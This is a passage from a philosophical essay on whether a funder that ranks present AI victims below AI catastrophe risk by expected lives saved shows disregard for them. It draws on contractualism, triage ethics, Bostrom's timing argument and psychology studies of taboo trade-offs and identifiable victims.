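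Verweij develops the idea through the 2010 accident at Copiapó in Chile, when a mine collapse trapped 33 men 700 metres underground. Getting them out took 69 days and cost between $10 million and $20 million, or roughly $300,000 to $600,000 a man. If only three men had been trapped, each rescue might have cost several million dollars, and the government could probably have saved more miners by making other mines safer. Yet people would have thought it heartless to stop drilling for that reason, and Verweij thinks they would have had a point. In a mining village, everyone feels a threat to a few miners as a threat to the village, and people give meaning to living together by standing with the families. He calls this *constitutive solidarity*, because it helps make the community what it is. He says that abandoning one trapped miner because the money could save more lives elsewhere might destroy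 the community, even though the miner's death alone would not.

Solidarity is a good reason to keep drilling for trapped miners, but it does little for most AI victims. Verweij doubts that it covers patients with rare diseases, because that would require a story tying their fate to the identity of the whole community. Angela Lipps, who went to jail after a false face match, had no community waiting for her as a village waits for its miners. A teenager in a suicidal crisis may be talking to a chatbot because he feels that he belongs nowhere. Solidarity also tends to go to people whom a community already regards as its own, and Verweij warns that a person's popularity or family connections could then decide whether they live. Meredith Whittaker and Alice Crary object to the ranking on behalf of people whom society has tended to leave out, and a rule that favours insiders would be poorly suited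 to helping them.

McKie and Richardson (2003), in *The rule of rescue*, offer a utilitarian version, in which rescues increase wellbeing by strengthening people's belief that their community places great value on life. A funder who accepts this can include that benefit in his calculation. In the invented example, he would put the victims' programme first if the reassurance it gave were worth more than 600 lives.

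But people get no reassurance from a rescue they never hear about, and prevention work on a chatbot rarely makes the news. The reassurance also depends on people not noticing that a community that always rescued the visible few at the expense of a larger number would not be placing the greatest possible value on life. McKie and Richardson raise a further objection to their own argument. They write that fairness forbids us to discriminate between people on morally irrelevant grounds, and that being identifiable does not seem to be a relevant one.

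### Saving fewer people to show that people matter

In *An Anatomy of Values* (1970), Charles Fried, another law professor, had objected to Calabresi's early version of the symbolic argument. Fried thought it odd to symbolise our concern for human life by saving fewer lives than we could. Funeral wreaths are good symbols of grief partly because they express it without causing more deaths.

The philosophers Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler made a similar point about HIV in 2009. Antiretroviral drugs keep people with AIDS alive, but at the time a fixed budget seemed likely to save more people if governments spent it on prevention. Brock and Wikler wrote that statistical lives saved "are just as real as identified lives saved" (quoted in Żuradzki 2018, *The normative significance of identifiability*). A man who never catches HIV because of a prevention campaign has as much to lose as a woman who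 is already ill, even though he doesn't know that the campaign saved him.

Ruth Macklin, who had called dignity a useless concept, disagreed with Brock and Wikler about the patients. According to Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *Exploring Ethics*, she and the physician Ethan Cowan argued that it would be unethical to let people with treatable AIDS get worse and perhaps die so that their drugs could be used to prevent infection in others. Johann Frick also criticised Brock and Wikler, in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*. Żuradzki reports that Frick thinks fairness gives us reason to put people who are sick now first, even if fewer survive overall, partly because we can identify them. Żuradzki is not persuaded. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* does not accept the argument either, and looks for the source of the duty to rescue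 elsewhere.

Like Heinzerling, Linnerooth (1982) questions in *Murdering Statistical Lives* whether names are what move people. She asks whether the public would care less about a ship lost at sea if nobody had a passenger list. Presumably it would not, because people respond to knowing that somebody is in grave danger.

Fried's objection and Brock and Wikler's are both strongest when the larger number really will survive, as with a prevention campaign that reaches millions. The statistical lives such a campaign saves are as real as any others, but the catastrophe programme will almost certainly save nobody. If it would have made no difference, a foundation that funded the victims' programme instead has not let people die for the sake of a gesture.

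### Justifying the choice to each person

*Contractualism*, the moral theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, seems to support the rule of rescue. It holds that an action is permissible only if it follows principles that no one could reasonably reject. We test those principles by comparing people's objections one at a time, so many small objections cannot add up to outweigh one large one. A patient who will die without an expensive drug therefore seems to have a stronger objection than any of the millions of healthy people whose risk would fall slightly if the money went to prevention.

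Verweij shows that this depends on when we consider the healthy people's complaints. Before anyone knows who will fall ill (*ex ante*), each can complain only about a slightly higher risk, so the patient's complaint is stronger. But some of them will die for lack of prevention, and their complaint at that point (*ex post*) is exactly as strong as the patient's. Scanlon allows numbers to matter when complaints are equally strong, and by definition there are more people on the side of prevention, so the rule of rescue fails.

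Both approaches have problems. Suppose a government uses the ex ante approach to set next year's budget for expensive treatments. People who are already ill when it decides get priority, while someone who falls ill a week later counts only as a person who ran a small risk. Verweij calls this highly arbitrary. The ex post approach would require absurd caution. Sooner or later an airliner will crash on someone too poor ever to have flown, and that person's objection to air travel would outweigh the convenience of every passenger.

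The two approaches also lead to opposite choices for the foundation. Ex ante, the chatbot users in crisis come first, because each of them has far more to gain than anyone else. Ex post, 8 billion people would each have a complaint about their own death. If we ignore how unlikely that death is, as Scanlon proposed, the foundation would have to fund the catastrophe programme even if it lowered the risk by only one in a trillion. (Verweij confines his own argument to risks that we can expect to materialise somewhere, and an AI catastrophe may never happen.) Whether anyone has a list of names makes no difference to either calculation.

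Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, tries to give identified people a limited priority even on the ex post approach. You must do one of two things:

- **Gun:** point a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person and pull the trigger once.
- **Box:** destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person.

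Zameska thinks you should destroy the box, though many people would say you may as well flip a coin because the expected loss is a sixth of a life either way. If somebody is inside, each of the two people can object that she might die, their objections are equally strong, and either choice is tragic but justifiable. But if the box is empty and you point the gun at a real person to protect whoever might be inside, you have put her at risk for nobody's sake, and you could not justify that to her. You avoid any chance of this failure by destroying the box.

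Zameska says that the person facing the gun has a *definite standpoint*, meaning that we know somebody is there, while the person in the box has an *indefinite* one. Contractualists care about being able to justify themselves to actual people, so when the stakes are equal they should give priority to people they know exist. A victim's name, such as Angela, matters only as evidence that the victim exists.

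If the box had a one-in-six chance of holding a hundred people, the same priority would seem to require destroying the box to spare one person a one-in-six risk. Zameska admits that this is extremely implausible and that some readers may take it as a reason to reject contractualism. One possible fix is to discount the objection of the person in the box by the chance that the box is empty.

Zameska's priority favours the 200 only over people who may never exist, so it gives critics of the AI ranking little support if the people in danger are alive today. All 8 billion of them are exposed to the risk. We don't know whether the disaster will happen, and the chance may be one in millions, but we know that these people exist.

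Daniels at first thought that the preference for identified victims could have no moral force. Arguments on both sides persuaded him that reasonable people can disagree about it, which leaves a political problem, because a government still has to adopt some policy. A private foundation has more freedom. If Daniels is right, neither putting the 200 ahead of the 8 billion nor deciding by numbers is in itself a sign of contempt for the group placed second.

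### Always in triage

In her 2016 essay *We are in triage every second of every day*, Holly Elmore argued that battlefield doctors openly face a choice that the rest of us make all the time. Money and time are limited, so however we use them, some people go without. She thought that when we pretend otherwise, we still make the choice but make it badly.

Stanford Law School's *On Trolley Cars, Blame, and Other Diversions* reports a similar view from Barbara Fried, a law professor there. Philosophers have spent decades asking whether a driver may divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Fried complains that such puzzles make tragic choices look rare and avoidable by doing nothing. A government makes such a choice whenever it sets a speed limit. Fewer cyclists die at 45 miles an hour than at 55, and almost none would die at 10, but nobody proposes a limit of 10. When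 opponents of Barack Obama's health reform warned of "death panels" for the elderly, his side denied it. According to Fried, they could not say that any health system with a finite budget will at some point leave an elderly patient without treatment.

Some people go further and call an inefficient choice a kind of killing. Linnerooth recalls that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa asked whether officials who depart from the most efficient policy are "murdering statistical lives". He had reason to be impatient, since a 1963 study found that the US Air Force was spending $9 million for each death it prevented with an ejection capsule for bomber crews, when road improvements could prevent a death for as little as about $1,100.

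John Graham, who later championed the lower value for older people's lives, made the accusation famous in the 1990s as "statistical murder". He and Tammy Tengs had examined 185 measures that save lives in the United States, from vaccinations to limits on toxic chemicals, which together cost about $21 billion a year. They calculated that spending the same money on the measures that save the most lives per dollar could prevent roughly 60,000 more deaths a year.

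Opponents of environmental rules used the figure as though those rules were killing 60,000 people. Lisa Heinzerling objected that most of the environmental measures in the data had never taken effect. Nobody was spending money on them, so scrapping them could not have freed any money for vaccinations. The study had shown that America could buy more safety with its money, but anyone who blamed environmental rules for the deaths was misreading it.

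"Murder" is also the wrong word for failing to rescue people. Otherwise, anyone who spent $4,000 on a holiday instead of bednets would be a murderer. And in Graham's example, nobody had asked whether the officials could have justified their priorities to the people who died.

Elmore's argument holds despite these exaggerations, but people sometimes read too much into it. If we are always in triage, we cannot escape responsibility by refusing to think about the choice, but it doesn't follow that we must choose by expected value. A surgeon can accept that she has to choose and still treat the most urgent case first or draw lots.

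### The case against slowing down

People who want to build AI quickly make the same accusation against those who want to be careful. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed that slowing AI down will cost lives, and that deaths which a blocked AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The statistical people are now future patients whom AI might have cured, and the people passing them over are regulators and safety campaigners. (Elmore is among the campaigners. She went on to lead PauseAI US, which wants a halt to the development of the most powerful systems.)

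Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more careful form in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Unlike in his 2013 paper, he leaves out possible people and asks what would be best for people who already exist. All of them will eventually die, most from ageing or disease, so he compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette. In his simplest model, people have about 40 years left on average, while those who survive the arrival of superintelligence could expect about 1,400. Building it then raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400).

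In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research can make waiting worthwhile, and in many of them the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. But the best plan often still involves accepting a high risk of catastrophe.

A cruder calculation shows how much the result depends on the inputs. About 60 million people die each year. Even if superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean about 60 million more deaths, or 0.75 per cent of the people now alive. If all lives count equally, regardless of how many years people have left, a year's pause would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who expects AI to cure only a few diseases would accept a pause for a much smaller reduction in risk.

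Neither calculation shows that a cautious person thinks dying patients matter less. Preventing a rescue is usually worse than failing to attempt one, so Andreessen's complaint is stronger than Graham's. But a harbour master who stops a lifeboat from leaving because he believes it will run down the swimmers is acting out of concern for them, even if he has misjudged the boat. Bostrom's comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, and here the patients include an 85-year-old with little to lose by going ahead and a 13-year-old who could easily wait.

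The rule of rescue can also be used against critics of AI. A woman with motor neurone disease who hopes that AI will find a treatment is as identified as Lipps, and in more danger. If concern for life requires us to put the person in front of us first, she can ask why regulators should make her wait to protect people whom a future system might harm.

### Three ways of not ranking

"Refusing to rank" covers several policies that have little in common. The table assumes that half the money buys half the effect, and counts only people now alive.

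| What the foundation does | Expected lives saved | What its trustees might say |
|---|---|---|
| Funds the catastrophe programme | 800 | "We save as many as we can expect to." |
| Funds the victims' programme | 200 | "These people need help now, and we know that we can save them." |
| Gives each programme half | 500 | "Both groups have a claim on us." |
| Keeps the money | 0 | "We will not weigh one life against another." |

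Keeping the money is the hardest option to defend. The trustees have ranked nobody, but 200 people die whom they could have saved, and everyone else faces slightly more danger than necessary. If their real reason is that they find such choices distasteful, they resemble the son who stays away from his sick mother to spare himself unpleasantness. Elmore and Fried are right about these trustees. But the reply that declining to choose is itself a choice doesn't refute the critics of the AI ranking, because none of them recommends doing nothing.

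Dividing the money still involves ranking, even though it looks fairer and the trustees could explain it to both groups without embarrassment. Half of ten million dollars comes to $25,000 for each of the 200 people the victims' programme would save, and a sixteenth of a cent for each of the 8 billion. If the trustees instead gave every person in danger the same amount, the 20,000 chatbot users in crisis would get $25 between them. So the trustees have to decide what counts as an equal share, and they probably settled on half because there happened to be two programmes. Compared with funding one programme alone, they also give up either 300 lives in expectation or 100 lives that they were certain to save.

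Putting present victims first can express different things, depending on the reason. One respectable reason is that it is worse for a danger to fall heavily on a few people than lightly on many. Linnerooth gives the example of two groups of ten. In one, two people each face a 10 per cent risk of death, and in the other, four people each face a 5 per cent risk. The expected number of deaths is the same, but many people would help the two first. Britain's radiation safety board made a similar argument when it proposed spending more to prevent a given total dose of radiation if a few people would receive it in large amounts than if many would receive it in small amounts. Nobody who received a small dose had cause to feel insulted, because the board based its proposal on the size of the danger to each person.

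A trustee could give any of the 8 billion this reason, "Your risk would hardly have changed, and theirs was enormous." It implies nothing about the worth of the listener's life. But telling a child who may well be alive when general AI arrives, "You are only hypothetical," would be false and dismissive. Heinzerling complains that analysts do the same when they treat a statistical person as nobody's daughter. "We had seen their photographs" would be little better, since it implies that the others would have mattered too if the trustee had seen photographs of them.

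Every triage puts someone second, so neither side can prove that a group was insulted just by showing that it came second. Each side has to look at the other's reasons.

### Who can notice the slight?

Critics might still say that disregarding present victims is worse than disregarding possible future ones, because present victims can find out about it. Lipps could read the foundation's annual report, recognise herself and be hurt, but a person whom a catastrophe might kill in 2050 has no reason to think that a particular grant concerned her.

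This difference matters for hurt feelings and for messages that a funder intends his victims to receive. But the critics already hold that disregard can wrong people who never find out about it, and they must apply that claim to everyone, not only to Lipps.

Present victims also can't always recognise themselves as the victims. Żuradzki imagines five women in danger, of whom Alice and one of the other four will die if you do nothing. You can save either Alice or the other woman, but if you save the other woman, you will never learn which of the four she was. He suggests that there may not even be a fact about which of them would have died, just as there may be no fact about whom a vaccination campaign saved.

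The 200 chatbot users are mostly like the woman among the four. If the foundation funds their programme and it works, nobody will know which of the 20,000 users it saved. If the foundation doesn't fund it, 200 families will know who died and when. So whether we can identify the victims depends partly on what the foundation does. By contrast, a catastrophe that would kill everyone puts everyone alive today at risk, so the people at risk can already identify themselves. It would be perverse to treat the fact that nobody would survive to complain as a reason to ignore the danger.

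### Can a funder wrong people who never exist?

Critics can point to a firmer asymmetry in the case of possible people. If the foundation fails to prevent a catastrophe and ten quadrillion people are never born, none of them can object, just as Jack can't object because he was never conceived. Zameska's box is different because it might contain someone.

So a funder who passes over possible people does not tell anyone that she matters less. The symmetry therefore fails for the figure of a billion lives, which consists almost entirely of such people. A longtermist can still say that the world would be worse without them, but that is a claim about value, and he could not also say that they were disregarded, as critics say of Lipps.

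The argument covers no one alive today, and not everyone in the future. Some children will be born whatever the foundation does, and those who then live under a dictator armed with AI will exist and have real complaints.

### The weight of past wrongs

Some present victims have suffered a wrong as well as a misfortune. If police jail a woman because of a machine's output and the state then spends its money elsewhere, its neglect continues the disregard it showed in jailing her. Verweij allows for this kind of case, writing that if society is partly responsible for a patient's severe illness, that may be a reason to pay for treatment that would otherwise cost too much. A city with a long record of wrongful arrests will also find it harder to convince Lipps that it ranked her below others only because of expected value.

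This asymmetry remains even when everyone at risk is alive today, because a danger that has not yet harmed anybody leaves no injury to repair. It depends on who is choosing, not on whether we know people's names or whether they will exist. North Dakota may owe Lipps compensation, and if Matthew Raine's allegations are true, OpenAI owes his family a great deal. Neither could meet that obligation by protecting a larger number of people from something else, just as a driver who runs somebody over can't give the ambulance fee to a road-safety charity instead. A foundation uninvolved in either case owes no repair to the victims or their families. It may have a reason to help people whom the responsible parties have abandoned, but that reason competes with its reasons for helping others.

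The people who may die in a catastrophe could also have a grievance. If a company is building a system that it believes might kill everyone, it is already imposing a risk on 8 billion people who never agreed to it. Heinzerling sees risk as an injury in itself. On that view, the company would be wronging those people now, even if the system turned out to be harmless, and the fact that its chatbot's victims had been hurt first would not excuse it.

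## How observers judge people who weigh lives

People's reactions to a ranking are evidence of what it expresses, though they don't settle the question. Psychologists have gathered a good deal of data on how people react to those who weigh lives.

### A hospital administrator and a liver

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) starts from *sacred values*, which a community treats as too important to weigh against ordinary goods. A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a child's life against money. A *tragic trade-off* sets two sacred values against each other, such as one child's life against another's.

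In one experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, who manages a hospital's resources, and Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In the tragic version, the hospital has only one liver, and an equally sick six-year-old boy also needs it. In the taboo version, saving Johnny would cost $1 million, which Robert could spend instead on better equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors. The stories also varied in whether Robert saved Johnny and whether he decided quickly and easily or after long and difficult thought. Each participant read one of the eight resulting stories and rated the decision on seven-point scales, and the researchers combined the ratings into an outrage score.

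| Robert's choice | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or money: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or money: spends it on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny or another boy (average of both outcomes) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants judged Robert more harshly for deliberating at length when he was choosing between Johnny's life and money, even if he went on to save Johnny. They judged him more favourably for long deliberation when the choice was between Johnny and another child, and which boy he saved made little difference. The reversal was large, accounting for about a fifth of the variation in outrage that the other factors left unexplained.

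Participants condemned a man for weighing a child's life against a budget, much as Strudler condemned his judge for weighing at all. But they didn't condemn a man who weighed the child's life against another life, and a foundation choosing between 200 people and 800 others would say it is in the second man's position.

### Two true descriptions of one grant

The foundation's critics could say that it has decided to spend money on researchers' salaries and computers when the victims' programme would save 200 people at $50,000 each. This is true, and it makes the decision sound like a taboo trade-off. The decision sounds like a tragic trade-off if it is described, just as truthfully, as a choice between two groups of people in danger.

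The hospital story has the same ambiguity. Better equipment and doctors presumably save patients, but the story didn't mention those patients, so participants may have condemned Robert for choosing money when he was choosing other patients. If he had said how many people the equipment would save, some participants might have forgiven him. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as a tragic or routine one.

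That makes outrage at a single description weak evidence of disregard. A better test is to give observers the funder's actual reason, including what the money is for, and see whether they are still outraged. In the case of the 800 living people, this test favours the tragic description. It is less clear how observers would judge the case of possible people. Someone who thinks that nobody loses anything by never being born may take the funder's reason to mean that the foundation let 200 people die for something that isn't a life.

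People also disagree about which trade-offs are taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked members of campus political groups about buying and selling things such as votes, transplant organs and the right to adopt an orphan. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly minded. Only 12 libertarians took part, so the exact size of the difference means little. Still, a board whose members all talk about lives saved per dollar may struggle to predict how its annual report will sound to Angela Lipps.

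Whittaker and Crary's complaint that the ranking harms marginalised groups most has a parallel in two experiments about insurance. In the first, 199 students judged an executive deciding whether to sell home insurance in three risky towns and three safe ones. Some of them also learned that the risky towns were mostly Black and the safe ones mostly white. When the executive refused to sell in the risky towns, liberals who knew this were the most outraged group, although the difference between them and the next group narrowly missed statistical significance.

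In the second experiment, participants set an insurance premium for a homeowner in a neighbourhood with a high risk of fire, then learned that 70 per cent of its residents were Black. Liberals cut the premium by $190 on average and everyone else by $22, although the fire risk had not changed. Some people, then, will judge a ranking of AI victims more harshly if they know that face recognition is least accurate for darker-skinned women. But the reaction depended heavily on participants' politics, so researchers could find more or less outrage by recruiting different people.

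### Would you trust someone who would push?

Observers may also distrust someone willing to sacrifice one life for several. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) tested this with a story in which a runaway tram will kill five workers unless Adam pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Participants learned that one person thought Adam should push, because five lives are better than one, and that another thought he shouldn't, because killing is just wrong.

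The 195 Americans in the first study rated the person who refused to push as far more trustworthy than the one who would have pushed (d = 1.07). Here *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. In a later study, 144 participants each played a game for real money with one of the two people. They could hand over part of a small sum, which the experimenter would multiply, and their partner would decide how much to return. On average, participants handed over 59 per cent of the sum to a partner who had refused to push and 40 per cent to one who would have pushed (d = 0.46).

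Participants who would have pushed the stranger themselves didn't trust a fellow pusher significantly more, so the result wasn't simply a preference for people who agreed with them. Bostyn and Roets confirmed the main finding in 2017, according to FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

In a further study of 740 people, whether participants distrusted someone who counts lives depended on the dilemma. Half of them read the footbridge story, and the others read one in which Adam can switch the tram onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead of five. As before, participants judged people who would push the stranger much less trustworthy than people who would not (d = 0.89). For the switch, there was almost no difference (d = 0.05), and 64 per cent of participants preferred to play the game with somebody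 who would divert the tram.

Everett and colleagues explain this by the difference between using a person and harming him as a side effect. When Adam pushes the stranger, he needs the man's body to stop the tram, but when he pulls the switch, he doesn't need anybody to be on the side track. The foundation doesn't need the 200 to die either, and unlike Adam at the switch, it kills nobody. So distrust of people who would push gives little reason to expect distrust of a funder who does triage. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* varied five features of such stories, including whether the sacrifice happens through action or inaction, and concluded that observers don't always trust deontologists more.

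In another of the studies, 292 participants thought a person who would push was less immoral if he said the decision had been very difficult (d = 0.55), but they entrusted him with no more money in the game. Observers also judged the hospital administrator more favourably for agonising over the choice between two children. A foundation that publishes its regrets may therefore improve people's opinion of it without persuading them to rely on it.

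People can trust someone more than another person while judging them less moral. In one study, 145 participants considered a story about a soldier caught in a trap who begs his commander not to leave him to be tortured to death. They entrusted more money to someone who would kill the soldier (64 per cent) than to someone who refused (51 per cent), yet they rated the person who refused as more moral. So even if a survey found that people were willing to trust the foundation, they might still think its ranking was wrong or insulting.

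### Rokia and the statistics

A defender of the ranking might say that people side with present victims only because they can picture them. This would be an example of the *identifiable victim effect*, the tendency to give more to a particular person than to anonymous victims. If that explained the objection, critics would be mistaking a quirk of sympathy for an insight into what the ranking expresses.

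The experiments that seemed to support this come from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). The researchers paid 121 people at an American university $5 each to fill in a survey, then invited them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old in Mali, and saw her picture gave an average of $2.83, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa gave $1.17.

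Half of the participants first read a short lesson saying that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The lesson made them more consistent, mainly by reducing gifts for Rokia to $1.36. Gifts in response to the statistics barely changed, at $1.26. In a study of 159 people, showing the statistics alongside Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43.

In a final study of 165 people, half solved arithmetic problems before deciding how much to donate, such as how far an object moving at five feet per minute travels in 360 seconds. The other half described the feelings that words such as "baby" gave them. The arithmetic group gave significantly less than the other group to an identified child, but not to statistical victims. Small and colleagues concluded that insight, in this situation, "seems to breed callousness". The effect was modest, explaining about 5 per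 cent of the variation in donations.

People gave less after doing a few calculations about moving objects, and they did not give more to anyone else. This finding strongly supports Crary's charge of callousness. It also raises a practical worry for anyone persuading donors to rank victims by expected value, because the donors might stop giving to present victims and keep the money.

But later research has found little effect. The psychologist Feldman, who helped try to replicate the Rokia experiment, summarises the evidence in a signed peer review. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which means identification accounts for 0.25 per cent of the variation in helping. The three studies best able to detect an effect found almost none. One of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation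 of 0.004.

Maier and colleagues then reanalysed the same studies, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They estimated the correlation at 0.002 and found the data about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Their replication of Small and colleagues' work also found no effect. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, identifying the victim explained 0.0 per cent of the variation, with an upper limit of 0.3 per cent.

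A weak effect may survive in particular circumstances, such as an appeal for money with a photograph of one poor child who is not to blame for being poor. The public has also responded on a large scale to people like Jessica McClure, the child who fell into a Texas well. But her rescue also involved suspense and a deadline, so we can't tell from it how much knowing her name contributed to the response.

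Identifying a victim seems to have little effect on sympathy, so defenders of ranking can't dismiss sympathy for Lipps as an identifiable victim effect. Critics also lose their best experimental evidence that calculation makes people callous, because a lesson in statistics can't reduce the extra sympathy for Rokia if she attracts none to begin with.

Observers may also favour the victims' programme for a reason that has little to do with respect. Small and colleagues describe research in which people cared more about the proportion of a group that a measure would save than about the number of people. The victims' programme would save 1 per cent of the 20,000 chatbot users in crisis, while 800 people are one in ten million of humanity. Someone who prefers the victims' programme on these figures may be responding to the percentages, and might change her mind if told that the catastrophe would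 kill 100 per cent of humanity.

### Testing the ranking itself

No participant in these experiments judged a funder who ranks AI victims. Robert and Adam choose between outcomes that are certain in the stories, and the people whose lives they weigh already exist. Participants didn't have to consider a 1 in 10 million chance or ten quadrillion people who may never be born. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI catastrophe, but they measured participants' own worries, not their opinions of a funder.

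The experiments on identified victims also group together two kinds of unidentified victims that are distinct in the chatbot case. Żuradzki noted in 2018 that he knew of no study that separated cases in which nobody happens to be able to identify the victims from cases in which there is no fact about who the victims are. The 200 victims the foundation could save may be of either kind, and nobody has tested whether observers care about the difference.

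A direct test would start with a foundation that can certainly save 200 chatbot users but funds another programme. Each participant would read about one of three alternatives:

- **Road safety:** a scheme certain to save 800 people.
- **Catastrophe, living people:** the 1 in 10 million reduction in risk, which the foundation values at 800 expected lives.
- **Catastrophe, possible people:** the same reduction, which the foundation values at about a billion lives.

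If participants saw disregard even in the road safety story, they would be objecting to counting lives. If they saw it only when the foundation counted possible people, they would be objecting to letting someone die so that others can come into existence. If their judgments of the road safety story and the catastrophe programme for living people differed markedly, that would suggest they were reacting to the long odds or to the subject of AI.

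The foundation's stated reason should vary too. Half the participants could read that it expects to save more people, and half that the chatbot users' problems are less "existentially serious", in Hinton's phrase. In three more stories, the foundation would instead help the chatbot users and leave the others unaided, to test the defenders' claim that putting present victims first insults everyone else.

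Researchers would have to ask participants separately whether the decision was wrong, whether it treated anyone as mattering less, and whether they would trust the foundation. The outrage score in the hospital experiment combined "immoral" and "unfair" with "foolish", so it can't show whether people objected to an insult or to a bad decision. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a small difference (d = 0.2) between any two stories, researchers would need nearly 400 people for each story, or about 3,500 for all nine.

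Researchers should also ask people whom AI systems have harmed how they judge the foundation and what they want from it, since onlookers may not notice what offends victims. If victims and onlookers disagreed, the majority view would not establish the public meaning of the ranking, just as it did not with compliments at work, so researchers would need to record people's reasons as well as their ratings. Few wrongful arrests are known, so researchers could interview Lipps and the others at length. They should not ask anyone in a suicidal crisis to read a story in which a foundation lets people like her die, so they would have to rely on people who have recovered and on bereaved families willing to talk.

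## Setting priorities without showing disregard

Under Premise 3, a disrespectful principle wrongs present victims even if they never read the funder's annual report, so a funder that ranks victims by expected value cannot answer the objection just by rewriting the report. But it can act on a better principle and still make the same grants, just as the squeamish son could stay away from his mother because he is contagious instead. So for each remedy we have to ask whether it changes the funder's reason or only the wording, and whether it changes where the money goes.

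### Reasons that people passed over could accept

The philosopher Norman Daniels thinks that reasonable people can disagree about identified and statistical victims. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels (2000) argued that people who can't agree on principles for rationing health care may still agree on a fair process. Some countries had set up national commissions to write such principles, but the results seemed too general and unclear to use. People disagree about how much priority to give the worst off, and some add up benefits to different patients in ways that others reject.

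*Accountability for reasonableness* is the process that Daniels worked out with the psychiatrist James Sabin. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in an update with the same title, list four conditions:

- **Publicity:** decision makers publish the grounds for their decisions.
- **Relevance:** the grounds are ones that the people concerned can agree are relevant.
- **Revision:** decision makers will change a decision in light of new evidence and arguments.
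- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

They add that decisions must not be discriminatory, so a funder could not use Oregon's view of disabled lives just by publishing it.

The relevance condition is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't require people to agree with the decision. A chatbot user in a suicidal crisis might agree that the number of people a grant saves is relevant and still think the foundation chose wrongly. The trustees would have overruled her, but they would not have treated her as if she mattered less. This answers the first half of premise 2.

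The condition is harder to meet if the foundation counts possible people. Daniels describes the shared goal as meeting the health needs of a population fairly, and someone who never exists has no needs and belongs to no population. Many fair-minded people would deny that the figure of a billion lives is a relevant reason for letting anyone die. A foundation that took the condition seriously might have to drop that figure. It would also have to find someone to enforce the process, since no health ministry oversees a private foundation.

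The framework does less to answer the complaint about "units of value". Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, points out that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) endorses the framework but relies mainly on the cost of each quality-adjusted life year. It considers factors such as a disease's severity or a group's disadvantages only when that cost is high. Badano objects that this can sacrifice one patient to a group whose members each have a weaker claim than hers.

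He also rejects the reply that people who add up benefits respect each person because everyone counts for one. A woman planning her own life can count each of her interests once, but that doesn't make them separate people. So counting equally shows impartiality between interests, but it is not enough to show respect for persons. Badano is right that trustees could meet all four conditions and still see people as Connie the Consequentialist does, though not everyone who adds up benefits shares her attitude.

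### A seat on the panel

Daniels thought that people affected by a decision should be able to appeal it, and that lay members should sit on the committees that decide. He drew on a study of two committees that chose new medical technologies, in which the single lay member of the cardiac committee was less effective than the three on the cancer committee. If the foundation seated Angela Lipps as the only lay member among ten economists, it would probably learn little from her.

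Together with others, she could show the trustees what their estimates leave out. *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* argues more generally that only the full range of people concerned can supply all the relevant reasons. Evidence from victims can change the estimates, so it can affect premise 1 as well as premise 2.

A poll of victims would be a poor substitute for deliberation. When the researcher Nord proposed a way to find out how the public would settle rationing problems, Daniels objected that it could not replace moral deliberation. Oregon's telephone survey shows why, since none of the people who rated disabled lives had to defend their ratings to a disabled person.

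Choosing the panel is also difficult, because everyone alive would benefit from preventing a catastrophe. The chatbot users would therefore belong to both groups, though they would know much more about the dangers of chatbots than about catastrophes. Possible people can't choose a representative, and a longtermist who offered to speak for them couldn't consult them.

By the foundation's own method, even funding a panel would mean saving fewer lives. If the panel cost $100,000, the catastrophe programme would have 1 per cent less money and would save eight fewer expected lives. But the panel might find that the foundation had overestimated the risk reduction tenfold, in which case moving the money to the victims' programme would save 118 more lives. The panel would be worth funding if the chance of such a finding were better than about 1 in 16.

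### Regretting a decision one would make again

In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), the philosopher Bernard Williams contrasted conflicts between obligations with conflicts between beliefs. If you believe a shop is open and then find the door locked, you give up the belief and nothing remains of it. But suppose you miss a lunch you promised to have with a friend because you are taking an injured cyclist to hospital. You did the right thing, but you still owe your friend an explanation and perhaps another lunch. Philosophers call what is left over a *moral remainder*.

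This idea answers the second half of premise 2, because a funder who recognises a remainder does not think the survivors make up for the dead.

Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why we should regret not acting on a reason that other reasons have defeated. The objection is fair, since we often have nothing to regret. If you take the train because it is faster than the bus, you needn't regret missing the cheaper bus fare, even though it was a reason to take the bus. For AI victims, Kant's definition of dignity can supply the missing step, because nothing makes up for a death in the way that the time saved on the train makes up for the extra fare.

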